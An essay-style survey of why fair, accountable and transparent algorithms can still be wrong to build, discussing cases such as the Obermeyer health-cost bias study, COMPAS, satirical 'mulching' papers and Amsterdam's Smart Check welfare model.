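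In this taxonomy, Raji and colleagues define failure more broadly than the word "malfunction" suggests. They count a badly chosen target variable as a design failure, and they class a task as practically impossible if no adequate data exist for the construct it depends on. So when they ask whether a system works, their question covers every fault in the table except an unacceptable goal.

### Cost in place of need

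The best-known example of a wrong measure is a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to choose patients for programmes offering dedicated nurses and extra appointments to people with complex illnesses. Hospitals wanted to enrol the patients with the greatest needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost in the following year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) estimated that correcting the algorithm's bias would raise the share of Black patients among those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

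The researchers obtained scores and health records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. For a given risk score $R$, they compared the average of an outcome $Y$ across the two groups. A score without this kind of bias satisfies

$$E[Y \mid R, \text{Black}] = E[Y \mid R, \text{White}].$$

The two sides were roughly equal when $Y$ was cost. Among the 5 percent of patients with the highest scores, Black patients cost \$35,541 on average and White patients \$34,059. But the two sides differed when $Y$ was health. At the score that triggered automatic selection for the programme, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients 3.8. Hospitals and insurers spent \$1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of conditions, so an accurate prediction of cost underestimated how ill Black patients were.

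Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target, and looked at the 3 percent of patients each model ranked highest.

| Target variable | Black share of the top group | Top group's share of all costs | Top group's share of all active chronic conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
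| Number of active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Changing the target nearly doubled the Black share and found more illness, but identified less of the spending. The share was still far below 46.5 percent, a figure that comes from a simulation. The researchers repeatedly replaced a healthier White patient just above the cut-off with a sicker Black patient just below it, until the two were equally ill. They could do this because they knew how ill each patient turned out to be, which no hospital knows when it has to choose. The 46.5 percent shows how large the bias was, and the table is a better guide to what a new target can achieve.

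Whether cost was the wrong measure also depends on what the programme was for. Obermeyer and colleagues concede that predicting cost was a reasonable choice, because the programme was partly meant to save money. A hospital that wanted only to save money would still do better to predict avoidable costs, since extra nursing cannot save money on treatment that a patient will need anyway. But if the hospital chose to predict cost knowing that sicker Black patients would lose their places to healthier White ones, and thought the savings justified this, the objection would be to its goal, and the same model would need a different remedy.

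Optum, the algorithm's manufacturer, repeated the analysis on a national sample of 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had a total of 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new target that combined health with cost cut this excess by 84 percent, to 7,758. According to a news report in the AI Incident Database, however, Optum publicly called the researchers' conclusion "misleading" because hospitals also relied on other data and above all on doctors' expertise. The study's figures give this defence little support. Doctors' final choices produced a programme that was 19.2 percent Black, compared with 18.3 percent if patients with the same scores had been picked at random. According to another report in the database, New York's regulators told Optum to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the study.

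Researchers have since used the case to test ways of finding such faults. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* presents a tool called AEquity, which identified the least biased of the three targets using only 1,024 patients, 3 percent of the available data. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* also examines the choice of inputs. If the target is cost, an input that reflects how easily someone can see a doctor will improve the predictions but make them a worse guide to need.

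### Testing a measure before using it

The hospitals could have discovered the problem earlier with methods that social scientists have used for decades. *Construct validity* is the degree to which a measurement captures the construct it stands for. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach divide it into seven aspects:

| Aspect | Question to ask |
|---|---|
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? |
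| Content validity | Does the measure cover the whole construct and nothing else? |
| Convergent validity | Does it agree with measures already known to be good? |
| Discriminant validity | Does it track something it should not? |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that did not go into it? |
| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what is already known about the construct? |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? |

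Cost is a poor measure of need, although it looks plausible because sick people usually cost more. It lacks content validity because it depends on access to care as well as on illness. Its discriminant validity is also poor, since only 18 percent of the patients selected were Black, surprisingly few given how much worse Black Americans' health is on average. It lacks predictive validity because Black and White patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy.

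Agreement with other measures can be misleading. An actuarial society had evaluated ten widely used algorithms of this kind, including this one, by how well they predicted cost. A hospital that compared one with another would have found that they agreed, because they made the same mistake.

A measure can also pass a test for the wrong reason. One data scientist interviewed by Guerdan and colleagues wanted to predict the "academic work ethic" of new college students. The model predicted grades from admission-test scores and treated students whose grades fell below the prediction as lacking work ethic. These students were more willing to copy homework, and the measure also tracked who stayed in college and graduated. Those results are some evidence of validity, but a student who works nights or looks after a sick parent may also have low grades for their test scores and be more likely to drop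 out. To tell laziness from lack of time, the college would have to find out how many free hours its students have.

Consequential validity is the most contentious item on the list. Jacobs and Wallach follow the psychologist Samuel Messick in treating a measure's effects as part of its validity, and conclude that people should not use a measure if using it would compromise values they want to uphold. Sometimes using a measure makes it less accurate. When school districts sack teachers over pupils' test scores, teachers start teaching to the test, and the scores become a worse measure of teaching quality. But a perfectly accurate register of a religious minority could also have terrible consequences, and calling the register invalid would wrongly suggest that someone should improve it. It seems better to count such harms as objections to the goal.

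*Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025) extends these methods to newer systems by applying Jacobs and Wallach's framework to large language models used as judges in evaluations. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) calls for standard procedures for testing target variables, and notes that assessing predictive validity only requires checking whether a proposed target predicts related outcomes.

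### How a team ends up with its target

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, offer an explanation for why teams skip such simple tests, based on six months that one of them spent working with a company's data scientists. A subsidiary they call CarCorp collected details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan, and sold these "leads" to car dealers. Its managers wanted to improve the quality of the leads so that dealers would keep buying.

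Nobody could predict "quality" directly, so the team agreed to define a good lead as someone a particular dealer would finance. But few dealers shared their decisions with CarCorp, so the team turned to credit scores, which it had for about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. Market research suggested that a score above 500 made approval much more likely, so the task became predicting whether someone's score was above 500. Many people were in the 476 to 525 range, and the models did little better than chance at separating them. The company halted the project two months later.

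Each step was a sensible response to missing data, but together they changed how the system would affect people. If CarCorp had matched leads with dealers, most applicants would have had some chance of reaching a dealer willing to lend. With the cut-off at 500, people below it might never have reached any dealer, even though dealers had sometimes financed people like them. Passi and Barocas do not say that matching was better, since it would also have reproduced dealers' existing prejudices. They observe that the team never explicitly discussed the ethics of the choice, which it made on the basis of cost and the available data.

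Guerdan and colleagues found a similar imbalance in 2023. The data scientists they interviewed were flexible about validity, but several had fixed cut-offs for accuracy, and one would not go ahead with a project if the AUC was below 0.7. Accuracy is a single number, but judging validity means weighing several kinds of evidence. One interviewee, who was predicting complications of diabetes, swapped heart disease for kidney disease as the target. The new target was closely related to the model's inputs, so the model's accuracy may have meant little. The interviewee accepted this because the aim was to demonstrate a method, and would have worried more about a tool for a clinic.

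### Criminals' faces

For some tasks, no choice of target would help. In 2020 researchers at Harrisburg University announced software that could supposedly predict from a photograph of someone's face whether they were a criminal, "with no racial bias". Raji and colleagues call this task *conceptually impossible* because the data has no plausible connection to what the software is meant to predict. They cite an open letter in which the Coalition for Critical Technology argued that appearance and criminality are connected only through society's biased way of deciding who counts as a criminal.

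Such software could still score well in a test. Suppose a developer collects photographs of 1,000 convicted people and 1,000 others, and a model sorts 90 percent of them correctly. The model might be detecting the lighting in police photographs, or the expressions of people who have just been arrested. It might also be detecting features that influence the courts. Ludwig and Mullainathan's work on mugshots showed that judges were more likely to release defendants who looked well groomed. If appearance also sways police and juries, faces will help to predict convictions even if they don't help to predict who commits crimes.

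A better photograph or a larger sample would not fix this. A conviction happens to a person, and the idea that "criminality" is a trait visible in the face is a theory about why it happens. A face can reveal the trait only if the theory is true, and accuracy on photographs cannot establish that. Yet companies sell such products. Sharma (2024), in *To Be, Or Not To Be?*, describes an Israeli firm, Faception, which claims to recognise terrorists from their faces and compares its objectivity to that of a blood test.

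Other tasks are *practically impossible*, meaning that the construct is real but the necessary data are not available. Raji and colleagues give the example of predicting where crimes will happen. Police know about the crimes that victims report and officers notice, and both depend on the neighbourhood. Raji and colleagues think that accurate data on all crime will never exist. They add that a task can be impossible for some developers and possible for others. For instance, American medical records are fragmented and designed for billing, so some predictions that are hopeless in the United States might be feasible in a country with better records. In such cases, collecting new data may solve the problem.

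Repeated failure alone does not show that a task is impossible, because we would also expect it if the task were merely hard. Showing that a task is impossible requires an argument about the construct, and such arguments are often controversial. Sharma calls systems that attempt impossible tasks "Impossible AI" and includes software that infers emotions from faces, but admits that this classification may be contentious. The Brookings Institution, a US think tank, wanted to ban emotion recognition in federal law enforcement because of its weak scientific basis. It did not call for a complete ban because it thought further research might produce something valuable.

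### Right answers to a bad question

Some systems have none of these problems. Passi and Barocas discuss American universities that predict how much each applicant is willing to pay and how large a discount would persuade them to turn down a competitor. Suppose a university has \$20,000 a year to give, enough to cover full tuition for one poor student. It can instead offer \$5,000 to each of four wealthy students who would otherwise go elsewhere. Each would pay the remaining \$15,000, bringing the university \$60,000 a year, or \$240,000 over a four-year degree.

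The university can measure its target, since it knows who enrolled and what they paid. The target matches the construct, and the task is clearly possible. But such schemes have shifted financial support from poorer applicants to equally qualified richer ones, and a more accurate model would make this worse. Passi and Barocas quote Jack Cook, a writer on data mining, who considers this kind of process ethically flawed from the start. He points out that aiming for the most diverse class with a given graduation rate would have led to different results. Fixing the problem would mean adopting a goal like that.

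Universities can reply that the extra revenue may pay for other things, including scholarships for poor students. This argument is serious, but it is about how universities should spend their money, which testing the model cannot settle.

### Does "does it work?" come first?

Raji and colleagues have several reasons for asking whether a system works before asking whether it is ethical. They observe that critics often take sellers' claims at face value and warn about capabilities a product does not have. They also think claims about performance are easier to test than claims about values, and harder to dismiss. In the United States, consumer-protection agencies can already act against misleading claims, and buyers of faulty goods have legal remedies. A regulator who can show that a product does not do what its seller promised can act without first settling what fairness requires.

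The savings can be made precise. Let $p_w$ be the chance that a proposed system fails a test of whether it works, and $c_w$ the cost of that test. Let $p_g$ and $c_g$ be the same quantities for a review of its goal. A system that fails either one needs no further examination, so the average cost is

$$c_w + (1-p_w)\,c_g \quad \text{if the test of function comes first,} \qquad c_g + (1-p_g)\,c_w \quad \text{if the review of the goal does.}$$

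Starting with function is more efficient when $p_w/c_w > p_g/c_g$. This often holds for products like those Raji and colleagues collected, because they fail frequently and can be tested on old cases, while arguments about values can go on for years. It does not hold for the universities' pricing models, which probably work. Nor does it hold where testing a system would mean building it and trying it on people, as with software to detect who is gay. So the order Raji and colleagues recommend is a good rule of thumb for a market full of shoddy products.

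A more serious worry is that the order of the questions affects what people infer from them. Sharma reports that in 2024 a group of Democrats in Congress asked the Justice Department to stop funding predictive policing unless someone proved that it did not discriminate and met standards for accuracy. People would naturally infer that an accurate and unbiased version would deserve funding, which many opponents of predictive policing would reject. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that a more accurate model would not address many of the ethical concerns, and point out that officers often do not live in the neighbourhoods they police.

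Sharma replies that complaints about bias have the same drawback. Critics who object that emotion recognition works worse for some races imply that it works for others, and invite companies to fix the difference. Pointing out that the task is impossible avoids this, because there is no working version to approve of. This reply succeeds for predicting criminality from faces, but it is weaker for tasks that are merely hard, because an objection based on errors no longer applies once the errors stop. In 2022 Raji and colleagues could cite a language model in Google's search engine that was asked what to do during a seizure and listed things *not* to do. Language models have improved a lot since then, so anyone who opposed medical chatbots only because of such errors would now need another reason.

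Critics can avoid the trap by stating both objections at the start, even if they investigate only one. A regulator might say, "This product doesn't work, so we are banning it. If it ever does work, we will ask whether anyone should use it."

### An essay grader that never gave a six

The four-way test can be applied to an essay-scoring tool that Guerdan and colleagues described in 2025. A large American education company sells the tool, which schools throughout the country use to mark essays from one to six. The head of the data science team recalled that an early version "simply never gave that top score". Some students refused to accept this and made as many as 60 attempts to get a six.

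The team had trained the model to do well on quadratic weighted kappa, a standard measure of agreement with human markers that penalises each mistake by the square of its size. This probably explains the missing sixes. Suppose an excellent essay has a 40 percent chance of getting a six from a human marker, a 35 percent chance of a five and a 25 percent chance of a four. The expected penalty for predicting six is $0.35 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 4 = 1.35$. Predicting five lowers it to $0.40 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 1 = 0.65$, even though six is the most likely mark.

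This is a malfunction, because a model that predicted human marks perfectly would give sixes whenever humans did. Unusually, the accuracy score hid the problem, since the version that gave no sixes was more accurate. The team fixed it by choosing a different metric, accepting some loss of accuracy so that students could get full marks.

The measure may also be wrong. The team had considered predicting several qualities of an essay instead of one overall mark. Its head thought this would be more valid, but the team dropped the idea because the code would be harder to maintain. To find out how much this matters, the company could ask experienced teachers to reread essays that received the same score. If the teachers found that some were well argued and others merely fluent, the company would need to predict those qualities separately.

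The task does not look impossible. Teachers judge essays by reading them, and the tool uses the same text, whereas a photograph leaves out nearly everything that bears on whether someone has committed a crime. Whether the goal is acceptable depends on how a school uses the marks. Few people would object to a tool that helps students practise and flags drafts that need more work. If a school used it to decide who passes a course, students could reasonably demand that a person read their essays, even if the tool's marks were as good as a teacher's.

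## Can a system be fair, accountable and transparent and still be wrong to build?

By the late 2010s, many of the ethical standards that researchers and technology companies had drawn up for algorithms required them to be fair, accountable and transparent. Fair meant free of biases that lead to discrimination, accountable meant that people could challenge an algorithm's mistakes, and transparent meant that people could see how it reached decisions. A school's essay grader could meet all three requirements and still face the complaint that a person should decide who passes. *A Mulching Proposal* (Keyes, Hutson and Durbin, 2019) takes this problem to an extreme in a satirical audit of an invented company that turns old people into food.

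### The mulching machine

Logan-Nolan Industries wants to solve two problems at once, an ageing population and a shortage of farmland. It used to pay elderly volunteers' families and render the volunteers into a nutritious slurry, but it ran out of volunteers. Its new algorithm searches social media and phone records for people with few social ties, checks photographs for those who look over 60, and sends drones to collect them. Focus groups dislike the plan, so the company asks the researchers to make it ethical.

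The researchers start with fairness, testing the algorithm on 900 photographs of employees and their relatives. It selects 44.6 percent of white cisgender men (men who are not transgender) but only 0.7 percent of non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders. The researchers call this bias unacceptable. The company's engineers add data on 3,000 more people, particularly women, transgender people and people of colour, and the rates become much more equal.

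| Share selected for mulching | Before the audit | After the audit |
|---|---|---|
| White cisgender men | 44.6% | 44.6% |
| African-American cisgender women | 11.2% | 51.1% |
| Non-binary Hawaiians and Pacific Islanders | 0.7% | 47.0% |
| Lowest of the 30 groups | 0.7% | 41.2% |
| Highest of the 30 groups | 44.6% | 56.9% |
| Simple average of the 30 groups | 9.0% | 49.6% |

The white men gain nothing from the correction, and every other group does worse. Statistical parity allows this because it requires only equal rates across groups, however high they are, so a machine that selected everyone would meet it.

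The researchers meant to compare false positives and false negatives, but their tables only show how many people the machine selects. Counting errors would not have helped much, because a false positive would be someone the machine wrongly identified as old and unloved. Anyone who counts false positives has already accepted that old and unloved people are the right ones to take.

For accountability, the drone tells people that the company has selected them and gives them ten seconds to object. Those who object in time speak to a human operator, who can reverse the decision. Afterwards, the family has 30 days to appeal. The company cannot restore their relative, but it will supply another elderly person of equal or greater "wholesomeness" at a discount.

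The company is similarly careful about transparency. The drone lists every variable the algorithm considered, such as how many birthday cards a person received, and the person's score on each. The public can try the model on a website, and the company gives up its right to sue researchers who examine the software. Real companies often block such research by treating their software as a trade secret.

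### What the satire proves

The argument can be put formally. Let $P(x)$ mean that system $x$ passes the tests of fairness, accountability and transparency, and let $A(x)$ mean that it is acceptable to build $x$. The tests are sufficient if

$$\forall x\,\big(P(x) \rightarrow A(x)\big).$$

"A Mulching Proposal" imagines a machine that turns elderly people into nutrient slurry. If that machine is fair, accountable and transparent but still wrong to build, it disproves the claim that any system with those three properties is acceptable to build. One counterexample is enough, and it can be imaginary because the claim covers every possible system.

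The machine would be wrong to build even if it clearly passed the tests. Someone could reasonably object that it fails them as described, because ten seconds is too short for a real appeal and the audit checked race and gender but ignored age, although the machine only takes people who look over 60. But suppose the company chose people of all ages by lottery, published its code and gave everyone a year to appeal to a judge, who would check that the draw was honest. The machine would then treat everyone alike and its decisions would be fully explained, but it would still kill people for food.

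The defender could then add a requirement that a system must not violate basic rights. That would rule out the machine, but the defender would be conceding the argument, because the new requirement is a test of the machine's purpose. Keyes and colleagues describe imagined critics who object that the company is "making people into sausage" and that better sausage-making would not help.

The same critics accuse the auditors of collaborating with the company by giving it a stamp of scientific approval. This is a separate claim about the effects of audits, which the story cannot establish. An audit might make a bad project look respectable, or it might turn up facts that help opponents stop it.

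### Values as a setting

Seven years after the original mulching paper, two of its authors returned to the idea in *Slurry-as-a-Service* (Hong, Eiger and colleagues, 2026). The paper satirises *pluralistic alignment*, which aims to make large language models reflect the varied and conflicting values of different groups of people. In it, a fictional company called ValueMulch lets each community choose its own moral code. Customers can pick a template such as "Dignity-First Mulching", upload a sacred text, or have the company infer their values from surveillance data. A language model then applies the code to select whom to mulch.

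The company tests its product in 32 communities. It measures success by the gap $|r - r^*|$, where $r$ is the share of a group that the model selects and $r^*$ is the share that the community wants selected. The gaps it reports for groups such as immigrants, disabled people and dissidents are at most 0.04. If a town wanted to mulch 30 percent of its dissidents and the model selected 31 percent, the gap would be 0.01, and the company would count this as excellent alignment.

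When people complain about the selections, the company discards their answers and replaces them with survey responses from simulated people. Its safety benchmark of 4,000 scenarios checks, among other things, that the model cites the correct section of the moral code while mulching. The company points out that the benchmark is widely used, but admits that it does not measure moral correctness.

In the 2019 story the auditors never ask about the system's purpose. ValueMulch does ask, and it accepts the community's answer, much as St George's accepted its panel's decisions as the standard for its admissions program. But the company worries that a community opposed to mulching would get a model that refuses to mulch, an outcome "which we never want", so its customers can choose only values that leave them needing the product.

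Hong and colleagues say in a note that they do not think all alignment work is evil. They object that treating values as a technical problem may not be enough if it allows technology to do harm. Many differences between communities are harmless, and a model can reasonably give different advice about funerals in Cairo and Dublin. The satire applies when a community's values include doing something terrible to some of its members. A model can then represent the community accurately and still be wrong to use, regardless of who should decide what the community's values are.

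### COMPAS without the disparity

In *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?*, Narayanan (2026) asks a similar question about a real system. COMPAS is a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. It became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported that it was biased against Black defendants.

*How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica reporters obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, where courts mainly used them to decide whom to release before trial. The reporters then checked who was arrested again within two years, counting medium and high scores as predictions that someone would reoffend.

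| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of those who did not reoffend whom COMPAS scored medium or high | 45% | 23% |
| Share of those who did reoffend whom COMPAS scored low | 28% | 48% |
| Share of those scored medium or high who did reoffend | 63% | 59% |

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, disputed the charge of bias. Both sides can cite the table. The first two rows show that COMPAS made harsher mistakes about Black defendants, while the last shows that a medium or high score meant about the same thing for both groups.

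Arithmetic makes this conflict hard to avoid. Let $p$ be the share of a group that reoffends, $v$ the share of flagged people who reoffend, and $m$ the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses. Then

$$\text{false positive rate} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{1-v}{v} \times (1-m).$$

In ProPublica's data, the reoffending rate $p$ was 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for White defendants. Suppose that in both groups 60 percent of the people labelled high risk reoffended ($v$) and 40 percent of the people who reoffended had been labelled low risk ($m$). The false positive rate would still be 42 percent for Black defendants and 26 percent for White defendants. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica’s COMPAS Data Revisited*, later found a data-processing mistake that had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake hardly affected the false positive and false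 negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding stands.

Narayanan asks whether using COMPAS would be just if ProPublica had found no racial disparity. A court that detains someone because of a risk score locks them up for something they might do. Critics argue that this fails to respect people as responsible agents, who can choose not to commit a crime, and that it shifts the justice system from rehabilitating people to confining them. Detention also places extra burdens on communities where many people are already in jail. Without claiming that these objections succeed, Narayanan argues that they deserve a debate, and that the argument over racial disparities has dominated instead.

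Stevenson and Mayson show in *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty* that preventive detention is open to debate. Many thoughtful people believe that the state may never lock up a responsible adult solely to prevent a crime. But democracies already use immigration detention and civil commitment, among other powers, to hold people for what they might do, and Stevenson and Mayson find it hard to imagine a government functioning without such powers. They take as given the American constitutional standard, which allows pretrial detention when the government's interest in safety outweighs the individual's interest in liberty, and ask whether detention meets it.

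To compare the two harms, they asked people questions such as whether they would rather spend a month in jail or be the victim of a burglary. The median respondent thought that one day in jail was as bad as a burglary, three days as bad as a robbery, and a month as bad as an aggravated assault. People who had been in jail or been victims of crime gave similar answers. On these figures, jailing someone for a month is worthwhile only if it prevents at least one crime as serious as an aggravated assault.

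COMPAS is nowhere near accurate enough for that. Even in its highest-risk group, only 2.5 percent of defendants were arrested for a violent offence within a month, so a court would have to jail 40 of them for a month to prevent one arrest. Some violent offences don't lead to an arrest, but even if there were ten offences for every arrest, the court would still have to jail four people to prevent one offence. Stevenson and Mayson conclude that no existing tool can identify people whose detention would be justified, though almost 500,000 people are in American jails awaiting trial on any given day.

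A tool that could predict serious violence almost perfectly would answer this cost-benefit objection but not the objection about respect for responsible agents, so people who hold the second objection have no reason to want a better predictor. Neither objection depends on race, and equalising the error rates would not answer either.

### Studying the whole bureaucracy

Narayanan thinks that asking whether an algorithm is fair is a category error, meaning that it attributes a property to the wrong kind of thing. He cares about how an institution treats people, and an algorithm's statistics may reveal little about that. When Kentucky introduced risk scores for setting bail, White defendants benefited more than Black defendants. Within any one county, both groups saw similar increases in release. But judges in mostly White rural counties became more lenient than judges in racially mixed cities,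 and no audit of the software would have detected this.

He finds the same narrowness in hiring. Companies that sell software for screening job applicants advertise that it has passed bias audits, but Narayanan knows of none that has let outsiders test whether its software predicts job performance. When journalists tested Retorio, a tool that assesses applicants on video, they got much higher scores for the same video after digitally adding glasses or a bookshelf. Even if such tools treated every race equally, Narayanan thinks they would demean applicants by making their prospects depend on performing for a machine. Employers mostly use them to fill lower-paid jobs in shops and call centres, and rarely to hire the engineers who build them. Fairness metrics usually cover one system at a time, so they miss this difference between jobs.

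Narayanan calls fairness in this setting "a bandage for a bandage", since the software itself distracts employers from hiring processes that do not work. But he admits that it is hard to test whether small improvements delay deeper reform. The charge that auditors are collaborators is equally hard to test.

Narayanan proposes studying "algorithmic bureaucracies", which include the organisation, its staff, its software and the people it decides about. The study would cover how the organisation chooses its goals, turns them into policies and applies those policies to individuals. Choosing goals is especially difficult. The political scientist Charles Lindblom observed in 1959 that officials rarely agree on their values in advance, and discover what they value by choosing between actual policies. Machine learning, however, requires someone to state a goal at the start. Narayanan says that algorithms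 for allocating donated organs have favoured getting the most benefit from each organ over other moral considerations, with little public awareness or debate.

A wider study would also consider options that a fairness audit leaves out. For instance, a welfare agency could spend less on identifying the neediest applicants and use the money to help more people. Narayanan wants organisations to state their goals in terms the public can understand and challenge. He thinks disputes over how much inequality a company should correct belong in democratic politics, where scholars can try to persuade people but should not expect to settle the matter.

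This is a better way to find out what a system does to people, but it does not guarantee an acceptable purpose. Logan-Nolan Industries could have clear goals, well-trained staff and a generous appeals office, and still mulch people. Narayanan would presumably answer that the public would reject the goal once it could see it. That is probably true of mulching, but the public does not always side with the people a system is used on.

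### Amsterdam's careful experiment

In 2021 the Dutch government resigned after an algorithm helped lead it to wrongly accuse nearly 35,000 parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Amsterdam was by then developing its own model, Smart Check, to flag welfare applications for investigation. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, examined the model with MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025) is their story, and *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* (Lighthouse Reports) gives the statistical details.

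The city had a respectable aim. It wanted to investigate fewer people and find errors in more of the cases it did investigate. It estimated that this could save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection. The city's caseworkers check every application and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit people's homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong.

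The safeguards were unusually thorough. Smart Check used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and age, and its designers chose a type of model whose workings people can inspect. They consulted data-protection officials and the consulting firm Deloitte, who all approved. The City of Amsterdam described the project in a public register, where it said that an employee would check the algorithm's results. Before using the model on live cases, the city tested it without consequences for applicants, and it also tested its caseworkers for bias.

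It wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups, so it judged fairness by the share of all applicants in each group whom the model wrongly flagged. Lighthouse's figures for the original model show how much the fairness assessment depended on this choice.

| People wrongly flagged, as a share of | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants in the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
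| Applicants with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Applicants whom the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first two rows and against Dutch applicants in the third. The team retrained it, giving less weight to past cases in which people with non-Western nationalities had made serious errors and more to cases in which they had not. This removed most of the gap that the city cared about, but it widened the gap in the third row and made the model less fair to full-time parents.

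In mid-2023 the city tried Smart Check on nearly 1,600 live applications. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, instead of fewer, and was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed. Women were now 22 percent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than non-Dutch ones. Lighthouse suggests that the model flagged too many people because over half of its training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people. Raising the cut-off could have reduced the number flagged, but it is harder to explain why the bias reversed. Published accounts differ on whether caseworkers screened the same applications during the pilot, so the comparison with them is less certain than the finding of bias.

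### The objection from the people it was for

The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member committee of welfare recipients, advocates and others. The council persuaded the designers to use fewer variables and to drop age. But in March 2022 it told the city that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should stop. It argued that using the algorithm was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent.

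The council was worried about discrimination too, but its argument about proportion would apply even to an unbiased model. Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, agreed that the caseworkers were also biased. She and other advocates wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living, the burden of paperwork and officials' distrust of the people they served. The website openresearch.amsterdam credits the council with "valuable input" on the algorithm's design and use. The council did supply some, but it mainly advised the city against running the experiment.

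Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, thought it had used every tool of responsible AI on a fundamentally bad idea. He questioned whether a government may use past data to judge future behaviour that it cannot predict. That objection fits COMPAS better than Smart Check, because Smart Check looked for errors in applications people had already submitted. He was more persuasive when he asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people who are entitled to welfare but have not applied. That system might use much of the same data and technology, so his objection was to what the city used them for.

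Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, saw Smart Check as a way to make welfare checks fairer and more efficient. He doubted that anything would have won the council over, because there was "too much emotion" in the group after past scandals. But people who are upset about past scandals can still be right that a system is disproportionate. The city could have answered the council by explaining why catching a few more errors justified scoring every applicant, which no bias test could have shown.

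### What a bias test can do

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, ended the pilot. He later said he would have found it very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project had continued for 20 months despite the council's objection, but the bias finding and the model's poor performance ended it within months of the pilot.

Bias findings have changed other systems as well. Narayanan reports that Amazon scrapped a résumé screener that was biased by gender, and that British police altered a risk tool that flagged too many people from poorer neighbourhoods. An earlier Pulitzer Center story reports that Rotterdam suspended its own welfare-fraud model in 2021 after a critical ethical review. Journalists later found that the model discriminated by ethnicity and gender. Narayanan counts only a few successes like those at Amazon and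 the British police, but he credits the fairness movement with the public pressure that made them possible.

A test can be worth requiring even if passing it is not enough to make a system acceptable. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) describes algorithmic fairness as a necessary but not sufficient condition for just AI. In the notation used for the mulching machine, necessity means $A(x) \rightarrow P(x)$, so a system that fails the tests is unacceptable. The mulching machine does not contradict this, because it passes. Hospitals that learned their software was overlooking sick Black patients had good reason to change it, even though no fairness test could have shown whether their programme was worthwhile.

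In Amsterdam, members of the Smart Check team wanted about another year to improve the model. If they had succeeded, the council would again have had to argue that the city should not score welfare applicants at all. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said in 2025 that the city would not use AI for this again. Applications went back to the caseworkers, whom the city's tests had found to be biased against women and Dutch nationals.

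The mulching papers cannot settle whether the council was right. Their argument depends on the premise that the machine is wrong to build, which readers accept because everyone agrees that killing people for food is evil. But reasonable people disagree about checking welfare applications for errors. The state has to protect public money, and catching a mistake early can save a family from debt, but each investigation is intrusive and most applicants have done nothing wrong. Someone who compares Smart Check to a mulching machine assumes that Smart Check is wrong to build, which is what the city and the council were arguing about.

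Elisabeth IJmker, a member of Amsterdam's city council, thought Smart Check's many protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling people is justified. She first heard of the project in March 2023, after staff had been working on it for years. By her account, the city's elected representatives were told about the pilot but had no vote on it.

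## Are there tasks that no computer should be given, however competent it is?

Some tasks are wrong to give a computer because their purpose is bad. Killing people for food is wrong whether a person or a drone does it, and a landlord who turns away large families wrongs them with or without using a model. People also object to automation when they accept the purpose, such as sentencing criminals or treating depression, but think a machine is the wrong agent to pursue it. For example, a student may agree that somebody must mark essays but want a person to mark hers.

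One way to tell whether an objection is to the purpose or to the machine is to imagine careful people doing the same work equally well and on the same scale. If the objection remains, it is to the purpose; otherwise, it is to the machine. In *A Response to John McCarthy* (1976), Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), predicted that governments would use speech recognition to snoop on telephone calls. A government with enough clerks to listen to every call would be doing the same wrong, so the objection is to the purpose. Speech recognition only makes the snooping affordable. Comparing it with a typist transcribing a dictated letter, which nobody minds, would wrongly suggest that the machine is the problem, because the typist works on a much smaller scale.

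### Weizenbaum and the computer therapist

Weizenbaum is better known for objecting to the agent, and his own program led him to do so. In the 1960s he created ELIZA, which held typed conversations and could imitate a psychotherapist in a first interview. According to *Wisdom and Machines* (Angus, 1979), Weizenbaum chose a style of therapy in which the therapist gives little direction, because the patient would then supply the knowledge of the world that the program lacked. To his astonishment, people hailed ELIZA as a first step towards electronic therapy for patients who could not get a professional. He responded with the book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

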